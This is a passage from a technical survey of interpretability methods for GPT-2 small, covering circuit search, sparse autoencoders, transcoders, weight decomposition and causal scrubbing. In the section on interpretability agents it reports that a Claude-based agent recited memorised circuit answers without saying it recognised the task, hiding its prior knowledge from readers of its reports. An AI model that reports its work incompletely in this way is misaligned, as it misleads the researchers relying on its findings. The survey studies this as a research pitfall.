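where *u* is the sender's output, *v* is the receiver's input and L is the measure of performance. This takes two forward runs and one backward pass, instead of tens of thousands of runs. Keeping the connections with the largest estimates matched the hand-built circuits better overall than ACDC did.

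The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the effect grows in a straight line. Suppose a component's activation *a* affects the output through 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), a curve that flattens at both ends, and patching changes *a* from 6 to −2. The output falls by 0.88, but the curve is almost flat at 6, so using the gradient there gives a fall of only 0.02. Averaging the gradient at five evenly spaced points between the two values gives 0.89. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied this kind of averaging to circuit search. The resulting circuits were more faithful than those from the simpler estimate, even though the latter shared many components with the hand-built ones.

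Agreement with a hand-built circuit is an imperfect test of a search method, because the hand-built circuit may be incomplete, as the one for names is. An algorithm that finds a head missing from that circuit is scored lower for finding it.

### AI agents and published circuits

These algorithms return a list of components without explaining what any of them does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of circuits that people had already found. For each head or MLP, the agent proposed explanations, ran patching and other experiments to test them, and wrote a description. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions. Four of the six circuits came from GPT-2, including those for names and greater-than.

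OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each description matched the published one. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component and scored fairly well. But Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered in a single response, without designing any experiments.

One reason for caution is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When asked about the name-prediction circuit, it listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and most of the others by number without running any experiments, though it wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. While analysing the circuit, it never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed its prior knowledge.

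To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was using the results and not only reciting from memory. With less scrambling, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

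Published descriptions can also be wrong. One study labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against that label would have lost marks for describing the head accurately.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no published answer. They swapped the QK matrices of two heads, and separately the OV matrices, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Two heads with the same function should be nearly interchangeable. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. For the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. For an acronym-completion circuit in the same model, the agent's best grouping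 scored 0.30 and the published one scored 0.16.

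## Translating activations into learned features

Heads and neurons often have several functions, so they may be the wrong units for describing what GPT-2 computes. The superposition hypothesis would explain this, because if feature directions overlap, a single coordinate, neuron or head need not match any one of them. If only a few features are active at each token, a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be able to identify them. It learns a long list of directions and describes each activation vector using as few of them as possible.

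### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activation vector *x* into a list of feature activations *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* and *c* are learned vectors. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, with length 1. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

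loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large activations, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a feature means, usually by reading the text that activates it most.

In an invented example, *x* is a 768-number vector from GPT-2 small, and *x* − *b* has length 10, so the squares of its entries add up to 100. The SAE has 24,576 features, of which three are active. Their directions are at right angles to one another, and the components of *x* − *b* along them are 8, 5 and 3. If the activations equal these components, the reconstruction accounts for 64 + 25 + 9 = 98 of the 100, leaving a squared error of 2. If λ is 1, the penalty is 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 and the loss is 2 + 16 = 18.

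The SAE can lower this loss by making every activation 0.5 too small. The error rises to 2.75, but the penalty falls to 14.5, so the total is 17.25. The penalty therefore makes activations systematically too small. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK SAE, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations. With *k* = 3, the SAE in this example would keep 8, 5 and 3. Some limit is necessary because an SAE that could use 768 features at once could reconstruct any vector perfectly even if its features were meaningless.

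### The cost to GPT-2's predictions

A reconstruction with only a small error in *x* may still lack something the model needs. To check, researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure the model's loss. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) tests 12 SAEs this way, one for the stream entering each layer. Each SAE learned 24,576 features from 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. With its real activations, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.3.

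| Stream entering layer | Active features per token | Variance explained | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 15 | 98.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 19 | 98.1% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33 | 95.8% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 44 | 94.9% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 50 | 93.9% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57 | 93.1% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65 | 92.6% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 54 | 91.1% | 3.52 |
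| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 3.57 |

In the middle of the model, the reconstruction raises the loss by about 0.15, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from 1 in 27 to 1 in 32. At layer 11 the increase is about 0.27, nearly as large as the 0.29 gap in loss that Baroni and colleagues measured between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. These increases are approximate because Bloom rounds the normal loss to one decimal place. Each increase comes from replacing the stream at only one layer.

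The number of active features grows with depth partly because Bloom used the same penalty coefficient λ at every layer. Residual stream vectors get longer from layer to layer. The error term grows with the square of their length, while the penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the penalty has less influence in later layers.

Variance explained only roughly predicts how much an SAE raises the loss. The SAE for layer 11 explains more variance than the one for layer 10 but raises the loss more. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in the last layers of GPT-2 small and at the first token. The first token's vector is very long, so it is easy to reconstruct with low relative error. Replacing it still raises the loss unusually sharply, probably because attention heads at later positions depend on it.

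Many papers instead report the share of the loss that an SAE recovers:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Setting the whole residual stream to zero badly damages the model's predictions, so even a mediocre SAE scores well by comparison. If zeroing raised GPT-2 small's loss to 10.3, an SAE that raised it to 3.45 would recover 98%. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

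A larger dictionary helps, with diminishing returns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares eight SAEs of different sizes for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, including these five:

| Features | Active per token | Recovered, compared with zeros | Recovered, compared with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 42 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
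| 24,576 | 43 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Increasing the number of features from 24,576 to 98,304 reduced the unrecovered share only from 3.7% to 3.0%, measured against averages. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the reconstruction error of their own SAEs, the fit was much better if the curves let the error level off above zero as the number of features grew. They don't fully understand why, but one possibility they raise is that part of each activation is closer to unstructured noise than to a sum of features.

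### What the features respond to

Some features are easy to recognise. Bloom found a layer 2 feature that responds to "President" and promotes presidents' first names. A layer 5 feature is active on short passages of thanks or apology. Gao and colleagues describe a layer 8 feature for text inside quotation marks. It is most active inside two nested sets and promotes tokens that close both. Another feature responds when a token breaks a repeated pattern, and makes further breaks more likely.

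Features also have narrower effects than coordinates of the residual stream. By Gao and colleagues' measure, ablating a feature effectively changed the logits of 10% to 14% of the vocabulary, compared with about 60% for a coordinate. Forcing a profanity feature to negative values made GPT-2 small swear much less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

The most frequently active features are less informative. In SAEs of several sizes, two features that track a token's position in the text were active on 35% to 40% of tokens. Another is strongly active at the first token and weakly active at many others for no apparent reason. Gao and colleagues suspect that these weak activations are interference between overlapping directions. Some of the most frequently active features also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, where the second seems only to cancel the first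 one's errors.

### Roles for all 144 attention heads

Kissane and colleagues used SAEs to survey every attention head in GPT-2 small. They trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, taken before the output matrix and joined into one vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. Each feature direction therefore divides into 12 pieces, one per head. The share of feature *i* that belongs to head *k* is

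share(i, k) = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

where d_i,k is head *k*'s piece of the direction. The SAEs used 3 to 21 features per token and recovered 76% to 99% of the loss compared with zeroing the layer's attention output. The researchers judged about 80% of the features interpretable, from a sample of 30 per layer.

They then read the ten features with the largest share for each head. In layers 0 to 3, most of these features concerned wording, such as single tokens or pairs of tokens. Layers 4 to 9 had more abstract features, such as families of related verbs or phrases that give reasons. Layer 10 still had some abstract features, while layer 11 mostly adjusted grammar and completed common pairs.

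All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of heads have several roles. The estimate is rough because ten features may not reveal a broader pattern that unites them, and an SAE can learn misleading features. The researchers therefore checked one head without using the SAE. The features for head 10.2, a backup in the name-prediction circuit, suggested that it copies digits in text like "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and completes web addresses. On prompts built for each task, ablating 10.2 affected the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

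The features also revealed a difference between two induction heads that had looked redundant. Head 5.1 mostly needs at least two tokens to match earlier text before it attends to the token that followed them there, while 5.5 needs only one. When the researchers shortened longer matches in real text to a single token, 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

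Their third result concerns the position signal in the name-prediction circuit. The three layer 5 features that mattered most for the prediction were all active on a repeated name that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and", so the signal might record which side of "and" the name was on. To test this, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. Prompts with different names and extra filler text preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. These experiments don't use the SAE, so its reconstruction error can't explain the result.

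### Transcoders

SAEs describe what is in the residual stream before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP changes it. That change involves thousands of neurons and depends on the input. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, that result doesn't show whether it always does so, or whether a feature for English surnames would activate the same later feature.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this by imitating the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output:

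loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

Feature *i* adds its activation z_i times its decoder direction d_i to the stream. A feature *j* in a later layer reads the stream through its encoder direction e_j. Leaving out LayerNorm's division, the direct contribution of *i* to *j* at the same token is

z_i (d_i · e_j)

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. Only z_i depends on the input. A similar product, multiplied by the attention weight, gives the contribution through an attention head's OV matrix.

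Multiplying e_j by the token embeddings shows which tokens activate the feature directly, as with a neuron's input vector. For one layer 0 feature, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests Polish and other European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn about some features without reading the text. For feature 355 in layer 8, they picked a token that activated it strongly and traced back the contributions to its activation. The token appeared to be a semicolon, and the two tokens before it a surname and a year, with an opening bracket a little earlier. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

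In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders raised the loss no more than SAEs with the same number of active features. The transcoders may have had an advantage, since the researchers tuned the learning rate only for them.

Dunefsky and colleagues also returned to the greater-than task, where the layer 10 MLP had the largest direct effect. On 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", the transcoder features that varied most each responded to a range of start years and promoted the years after that range. Head 9.1 carried the start year to these features, as the earlier study had found. The MLP may therefore compare years using a small set of overlapping ranges.

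The researchers then zeroed everything in the layer except the features that varied most, and did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units left, the features did better than the neurons. The 24th feature promoted all the years about equally, and adding it sharply reduced performance. The full transcoder didn't match the original MLP either. The comparison may favour transcoders, because most of their features are already zero on any given token, while GPT-2's inactive neurons usually have small negative values that zeroing removes.

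Interpreting the fixed connections requires the same caution as interpreting other weights. According to Turner, Wu and Batson's note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the connected features were never active together.

### Replacing most of the model

An ordinary transcoder feature writes only to its own layer's MLP output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the transcoder doesn't have to learn the same feature again at each layer. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text and, according to Neuronpedia, used them to study the greater-than task.

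There are two ways to run the model with such a transcoder. A full replacement model uses the reconstruction in place of every MLP's output, so errors in early layers affect later ones. A local replacement model adds back the difference between the reconstruction and the real output on the prompt being studied. This makes its MLP outputs correct however good the features are, so its agreement with GPT-2 isn't evidence that the features are sufficient. The added differences contain whatever the features miss, and they remain unexplained.

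These methods leave the attention patterns unexplained. Dunefsky and colleagues take the patterns as given, which means that they can trace what a head moved but not why it attended there. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, tries to close this gap in GPT-2 by replacing the MLPs, the attention values, and the queries and keys at every layer. One transcoder finds features for the queries and another for the keys, typically with 10 to 20 active per token. With biases left out, the score that a head gives to position *s* from position *t* becomes

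score(t, s) = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j (u_i · w_j) / 8

where q_i and k_j are the activations of the query and key features, and u_i and w_j are the directions they write for that head. This again separates a fixed part, u_i · w_j, from a part that depends on the text. With 15 features active on each side, 225 pairs make up a single score. Errors in these scores can do a different kind of harm from errors in an MLP, because they can make a head read from the wrong position.

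### An audit of name-prediction failures

If features correspond to what the model computes, they might show why it fails. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 name-prediction prompts and recorded the features of Bloom's layer 8 SAE. The model got 239 right (79.7%), whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% in 2022.

Most of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, while the audit had the model generate text and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. If the model continues with "the", the audit counts a failure even when "Mary" is far more likely than "John". This can easily happen because the right name gets only about half the probability on average. The prompts also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

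The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where somebody gives away "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. This is probably because "the" often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the car". If so, we can learn little from these failures about how the model chooses between two names.

The feature most strongly associated with failure was number 17,491, automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". Its activation averaged 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. It was active almost only on the 45 prompts about keys, including the three that the model got right, so it was detecting a word that happened to appear mostly in failed prompts.

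Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks that support this reading. When they removed the feature from the stream, the model got two of the 45 prompts right, down from three. A simple classifier predicted failures equally well from the 768 raw numbers and from the 100 most relevant features, scoring 0.93 in both cases (chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1). When they repeated the audit with other random sets of prompts, 75% to 93% of the prompts with "keys" still failed, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five sets. The SAE did make the pattern easier to notice, because one of its features had a readable label that pointed to the word.

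### Splitting, absorption and training choices

The most direct objection to SAEs and transcoders is that the part they fail to reconstruct may contain what a researcher is looking for. Better training methods and larger dictionaries have reduced the error, but the diminishing returns in GPT-2 small suggest that larger dictionaries alone won't eliminate it. The best reply so far is to use features as a source of hypotheses and test those hypotheses on the original model, as Kissane and colleagues did with "and". This works for single claims, but it doesn't justify treating the list of features as a complete account of a layer.

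Another objection is that the features found depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, one feature for surnames may split into separate features for Polish and English surnames. Neither version is wrong, and a researcher can choose the level of detail that suits the task. But this means GPT-2 has no single correct number of features, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* rejects the idea that SAEs recover one basic set.

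Absorption is a more serious problem because it makes descriptions misleading. Suppose the model represents "starts with s" and "snake" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when it reads the word "snake". If an SAE has a feature for each direction, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single "snake" feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41. Training therefore favors leaving the "starts with s" feature inactive on "snake". That feature would then look like a detector for words starting with "s" with an unexplained exception, although the model has no such exception. Training with TopK still favors this, because one feature takes up fewer of the *k* places than two.

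Training choices also affect an SAE's features. Bloom's layer 8 SAE has the same number of features, penalty, learning rate and amount of training text as the 24,576-feature SAE in the size comparison, but it uses 65 features per token while the other uses 43. Less visible training details must account for the difference. In Bloom's first three SAEs, between 17% and 20% of the features were never active, and a bug had disabled part of the method meant to prevent this. Gao and colleagues found that setting *k* to 512 produced many features that were active much of the time and harder to interpret.

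If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, there is less reason to train a second network than it seemed. Neuronpedia, which hosts Bloom's features for GPT-2 small, added the model's own MLP neurons in November 2026, so anyone can now compare the two.

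## Splitting the weights into learned components

A sparse autoencoder can show that GPT-2 small represents a repeated name, but not which weights produce or use that information. A transcoder's features don't correspond to particular weights in GPT-2 either, because they belong to a separate network. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods developed since 2025, splits the weight matrices into simple pieces and looks for the few that matter on each input.

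### Pieces that read and write

As in singular value decomposition, the simplest piece of a matrix is a rank-one matrix, the product uvᵀ of two vectors, where *v* determines what the piece reads from an input *x* and *u* what it writes. A decomposition expresses a weight matrix as a sum of such pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, so Wx = Σ_c (v_c · x) u_c

Singular value decomposition requires the pieces to be at right angles, allows no more of them than the rank of W, and ignores which inputs the model actually receives. Without those limits, a matrix has endlessly many decompositions. Researchers narrow them down with three aims:

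- The pieces should sum to the original matrix.
- Only a few should be needed on any one input.
- Removing the others, in any combination and to any degree, should leave the model's output unchanged.

For example, suppose W has rows (2, −2) and (0, 3), and its input is always a multiple of a = (1, 0) or b = (1, 1). It turns *a* into (2, 0) and *b* into (0, 3). One decomposition is

W = (2, 0)(1, −1)ᵀ + (0, 3)(0, 1)ᵀ

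Of these two pieces, A reads 1 from *a* and 0 from *b*, and B reads 0 from *a* and 1 from *b*. Each input therefore needs only one piece, and removing any fraction of the other has no effect. Singular value decomposition also gives two pieces, but each input needs both. They write vectors of length 1.35 and 1.47 on *a*, and 2.21 and 2.03 on *b*.

The words "in any combination" rule out a kind of false decomposition. If we add two more pieces, (5, 5)(1, 0)ᵀ and its negative, the four pieces still sum to W, and removing both new pieces has no effect on the output for input *a*. But removing only the negative one changes the output from (2, 0) to (7, 5). Only a test that removes pieces separately can show that the new pair has nothing to do with how W works.

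### From toy models to a small language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps a fixed number of the top ones, and trains their sum to give the same output as the full model. It also trains all the components to add up to the original weights and keeps each one simple. The researchers call matching the original weights faithfulness. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns only behavior, because different weights can behave alike.

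Tests of the method used toy models whose mechanisms were already known. One model compresses five input features into two numbers using a 2 × 5 matrix. The method split this matrix into five components, one for each feature, while singular value decomposition could have found at most two. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. The method was also brittle on this small model and needed a special adjustment to work.

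Each component in this method is as large as the whole model, so 1,000 components for GPT-2 small would take 124 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on choosing the right number of components to keep. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They used rank-one pieces, which take only 1,536 numbers each for a 768 × 768 matrix, and trained small networks to predict each piece's importance *g* on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply every piece by

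m = g + (1 − g) r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. The model must still give nearly the same output, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero. A piece can therefore count as unimportant only if the model tolerates its removal. This method recovered the known mechanisms in harder toy models, but the study didn't apply it to a language model.

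Random removal can miss combinations of pieces whose removal would change the output a lot. Suppose 1,000 pieces judged unimportant each change a logit by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. With random multipliers, the changes mostly cancel and typically leave an error of about 0.09. Removing only the pieces that lower the logit would raise it by 5.

Goodfire's adversarial parameter decomposition, published in May 2026, searches for such combinations during training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it to split 24 weight matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model is as wide as GPT-2 small, but Goodfire trained it separately, and it handles positions differently. Of the 38,912 pieces available, the decomposition used about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each token. Providing up to four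 times as many pieces didn't increase the number used, so the method seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders.

The full model had a loss of 2.71. With only the important pieces active, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers applied the importances. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition was robust only to a limited search for harmful removals. The KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think more robustness is achievable, but they don't want complete robustness because, as in the example with 1,000 pieces, an adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects that have nothing to do with how the model normally works.

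Bushnaq and colleagues tested the model on "The princess lost", after which it gives "her" a probability of 59%. With only six learned components, the probability rises to 90%, but it falls below 0.05% when an adversary chooses how much of the other components to remove. A larger set of 150 components holds it at 44% under the same test. The six components can produce the answer, but they are an incomplete explanation because they don't include what normally keeps other parts of the model from producing a different one. The researchers expect the same problem in any circuit tested without an adversary. That would include the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small, whose faithfulness test removed all the heads outside the circuit at once.

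They also found that most query and key pieces have weight in several attention heads. In layer 1, a single pair of pieces makes several heads attend to recent tokens. If GPT-2 is similar, labels such as "previous-token head" may describe parts of a mechanism that spans a whole layer.

### Two facts about athletes

The earliest decomposition of GPT-2 small covers only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) used the stochastic method and allowed up to 768 pieces per matrix. Only 96 pieces were active across both sentences.

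The two training sentences need only a small part of GPT-2, so most of the pieces are free to learn a shortcut. For example, a few pieces in the last layer could write "golf" into the residual stream, and the importance penalty would then switch off all the others. This would reproduce the output without explaining how GPT-2 produces it. Christensen and Smith therefore replaced only a random subset of layers with pieces at each training step and kept the original weights in the rest. A shortcut then can't depend on any other layer being replaced, and it may conflict with the original weights.

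In the MLP of layer 0, they found two pieces that were active only on "obe" and "Bryant" and one that was active only on "Woods". To remove a piece from the original matrix, they subtracted everything W does along its two directions:

W ← W − (ûᵀWv̂) ûv̂ᵀ

where û and v̂ are *u* and *v* scaled to length 1. This made GPT-2 much less likely to name the right sport and had far less effect on 100 other statements of fact. For Bryant, removing both pieces worked best. The researchers suggest that "Kobe" is already strongly associated with basketball, while "Tiger" usually isn't a name. After the edit for Woods, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

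Christensen and Smith conclude that the link from athlete to sport may begin in the first MLP, not in the middle layers that causal tracing had pointed to in GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing on their own two sentences in GPT-2 small pointed to layers 0 to 5. They also deleted the whole MLP in the layer where editing the Bryant fact works best, and the model could still give the answer. They take this as conclusive evidence that the fact isn't stored there, but other layers might have compensated, as the backup heads do in the name-prediction task.

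The evidence for layer 0 has another possible explanation. The first MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, so removing a piece that responds to "Bryant" may stop later layers from recognising the name. The model would then lose every fact about Bryant, including his sport. The test with the question reversed can't rule this out, because that prompt doesn't contain the athlete's name. A better test would be to prompt the edited model for Bryant's birthplace, but the study doesn't report one like it.

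The count of 96 also doesn't account for heads with no active query or key pieces, which still attend equally to every available token. Christensen and Smith call their evaluation qualitative, and they didn't test the decomposition against an adversary.

### All 72 matrices, tied to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. They argue that a matrix can be decomposed in too many ways for its weights alone to determine the right one, and that the model's activations can help to choose among them.

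Their method trains something like a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and gives each of its features one piece of the weight matrix. The piece is active only when the feature is. With g_c equal to 1 for active features and 0 for the rest, the pieces approximate the matrix's output as

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Training minimises

loss = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²

where *r* is the residual stream vector and r̂ is its reconstruction from the features. The pieces learn to match the output of their own matrix instead of the model's final prediction, which makes the method easier to use on deep models.

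Each of the 72 matrices has 6,144 pieces, for a total of 442,368. On average, 32 pieces per matrix are active at each token, or about 2,300 across the model. The read and write vectors contain about 1.02 billion numbers, twelve times as many as the matrices they describe.

Cao and colleagues used these pieces to study "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For a head of each main type, they found the query and key pieces that contributed most to the expected attention and subtracted them from the weights. In these four heads, that attention fell:

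| Head | What the query pieces respond to | What the key pieces respond to | Attention that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate-token | "John" | "John" | Second "John" to first |
| 5.5, induction | Names | Tokens after a name | Second "John" to "went" |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | Prepositions | Names and pronouns, especially repeated ones | "to" to second "John" |
| 9.6, name mover | Prepositions, and contexts around a name | Names | "to" to "Mary" |

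These results are partly expected, because an attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key pieces, so removing the largest contributions should lower it. Still, the experiment shows that the learned pieces correspond to something in GPT-2's real weights. The researchers measured how each head's attention changed, but not whether the edited model stopped predicting "Mary".

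Other tests support some of the labels. On random tokens that appeared twice, one output piece in head 5.5 was much more active the second time, as an induction piece should be. An output piece in head 3.0 responded strongly to repeated tokens and repeated names. Both contribute to value pieces in head 8.6 that respond more to repeated names. These contributions suggest how the induction heads help identify "John" as the repeated name, a question the original circuit study left open. But they were calculated without LayerNorm and on a single prompt.

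The decomposition only partly explains the final step. In name mover 9.6, the most important value piece at "Mary" responds to words for women. It promotes an output piece that predicts female names and suppresses one that predicts male names. This could help GPT-2 choose "Mary" over "John", but not "Mary" over "Alice". GPT-2 small almost always chooses correctly between random names, yet the decomposition contains no piece specific to "Mary". Cao and colleagues suggest that splitting each matrix into more pieces might reveal finer distinctions. They also found many similar pieces for "token after a name", only a few of which mattered, and couldn't tell whether the similar pieces were redundant or had different functions. They didn't examine the three-name prompts from the original circuit study.

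### An odd-one-out test

Cao and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial decomposition on one GPT-2 matrix, the input matrix of the layer 0 MLP. They gave a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, four passages on which a piece was active and a fifth taken from a different piece's passages, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

| Method | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 |
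| Transcoder, treated as pieces of the matrix | 0.54 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 |
| Adversarial decomposition, ignoring importances below 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Guessing | 0.20 |

The score of 0.53 is probably fairer to adversarial decomposition, because Goodfire had already recommended ignoring such low importances, which barely reduced its own model's accuracy. The new method still did better, but its developers ran the whole comparison, including training the rival method. The test also measures only whether the passages for a piece have something in common, whereas adversarial decomposition mainly aims to make unimportant pieces safe to remove.

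In another test on the same matrix, the researchers removed pieces to change one chosen feature of a separate sparse autoencoder. With their method, the change was 3.1 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. With adversarial decomposition, the figure was 0.9, no better than random. Using autoencoder features as the target may favour a method that learns its pieces alongside such features.

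### Whether this is still faithful to the weights

Cao and colleagues gave up two of the original aims. Their pieces don't have to sum to W, and they aren't tested during training with only some of the inactive ones removed. The pieces only have to reproduce what W does to the activations seen in training. In the 2 × 2 example, if every input were a multiple of *a*, the single piece (2, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ would reproduce every output. But its second column is (0, 0), while the second column of W is (−2, 3). On unfamiliar text, pieces like this could describe a computation that GPT-2 doesn't perform.

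The method therefore shares some weaknesses with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of the method, and they suspect that feature splitting produced some of the similar pieces for tokens after names.

However, none of these methods relies on the weights alone. Even in the 2 × 2 example, pieces A and B are a good choice only because the inputs are multiples of *a* and *b*. The earlier methods also trained on sample inputs, and the stochastic and adversarial versions predict importance from activations. The advantage of all these methods is that the pieces must sum to the original matrix, which anyone can check without running the model.

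It may be possible to tie pieces to activations and keep this requirement. When Cao and colleagues added it to the transcoder version for the GPT-2 matrix, the odd-one-out score fell only from 0.54 to 0.45. Training the same version to tolerate random removals lowered it more, to 0.18. Removal training doesn't always lower the score, though. Leaving it out of a variant of adversarial decomposition that also learned to match the matrix's own output lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.28. Cao and colleagues still think tolerance to removal is valuable, but they are unsure whether it is achievable, and they haven't yet added either requirement to their own method.

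## How explanations of GPT-2 are tested

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality expose some errors in a circuit, just as new text can expose a bad neuron description and reconstruction error a poor autoencoder. Other errors need tests of their own:

| How an explanation can be wrong | How researchers check |
|---|---|
| A component carries different information from what the explanation claims | Swap in activations that should be equivalent (causal scrubbing) |
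| A circuit scores well under only one kind of ablation | Score it again with other kinds |
| A circuit has unnecessary parts, or is no better than a random one | Compare it statistically with random circuits |
| An intervention creates the effect that it seems to reveal | Patch the whole component too, and compare |
| The evidence comes from too few prompts | Keep testing until the risk of a false claim is below a set limit |
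| Another explanation fits equally well | Test every small set of components, and compare separately trained models |

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation shows whether a component matters, but not whether a description of its function is correct. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) proposes a way to test the description. Any description implies that some differences between inputs don't affect the component. A researcher can therefore replace the component's activation with its activation on another input that differs only in those respects. If the description is correct, the model should behave as before.

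Suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carry only the position of the repeated name. In the prompt where Mary and John go to the store and John gives away a drink, the repeated name is the second name in the opening clause. The same is true of "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". If the claim is right, the heads' outputs from the Alice prompt should work just as well in the Mary prompt.

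Wang and colleagues ran almost this test when they separated the position signal from the token signal. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Position alone accounts for 69% of the original difference, so the claim is incomplete. Adding "and which name it is" would improve the claim, but replacements would then have to come from prompts that also repeat "John".

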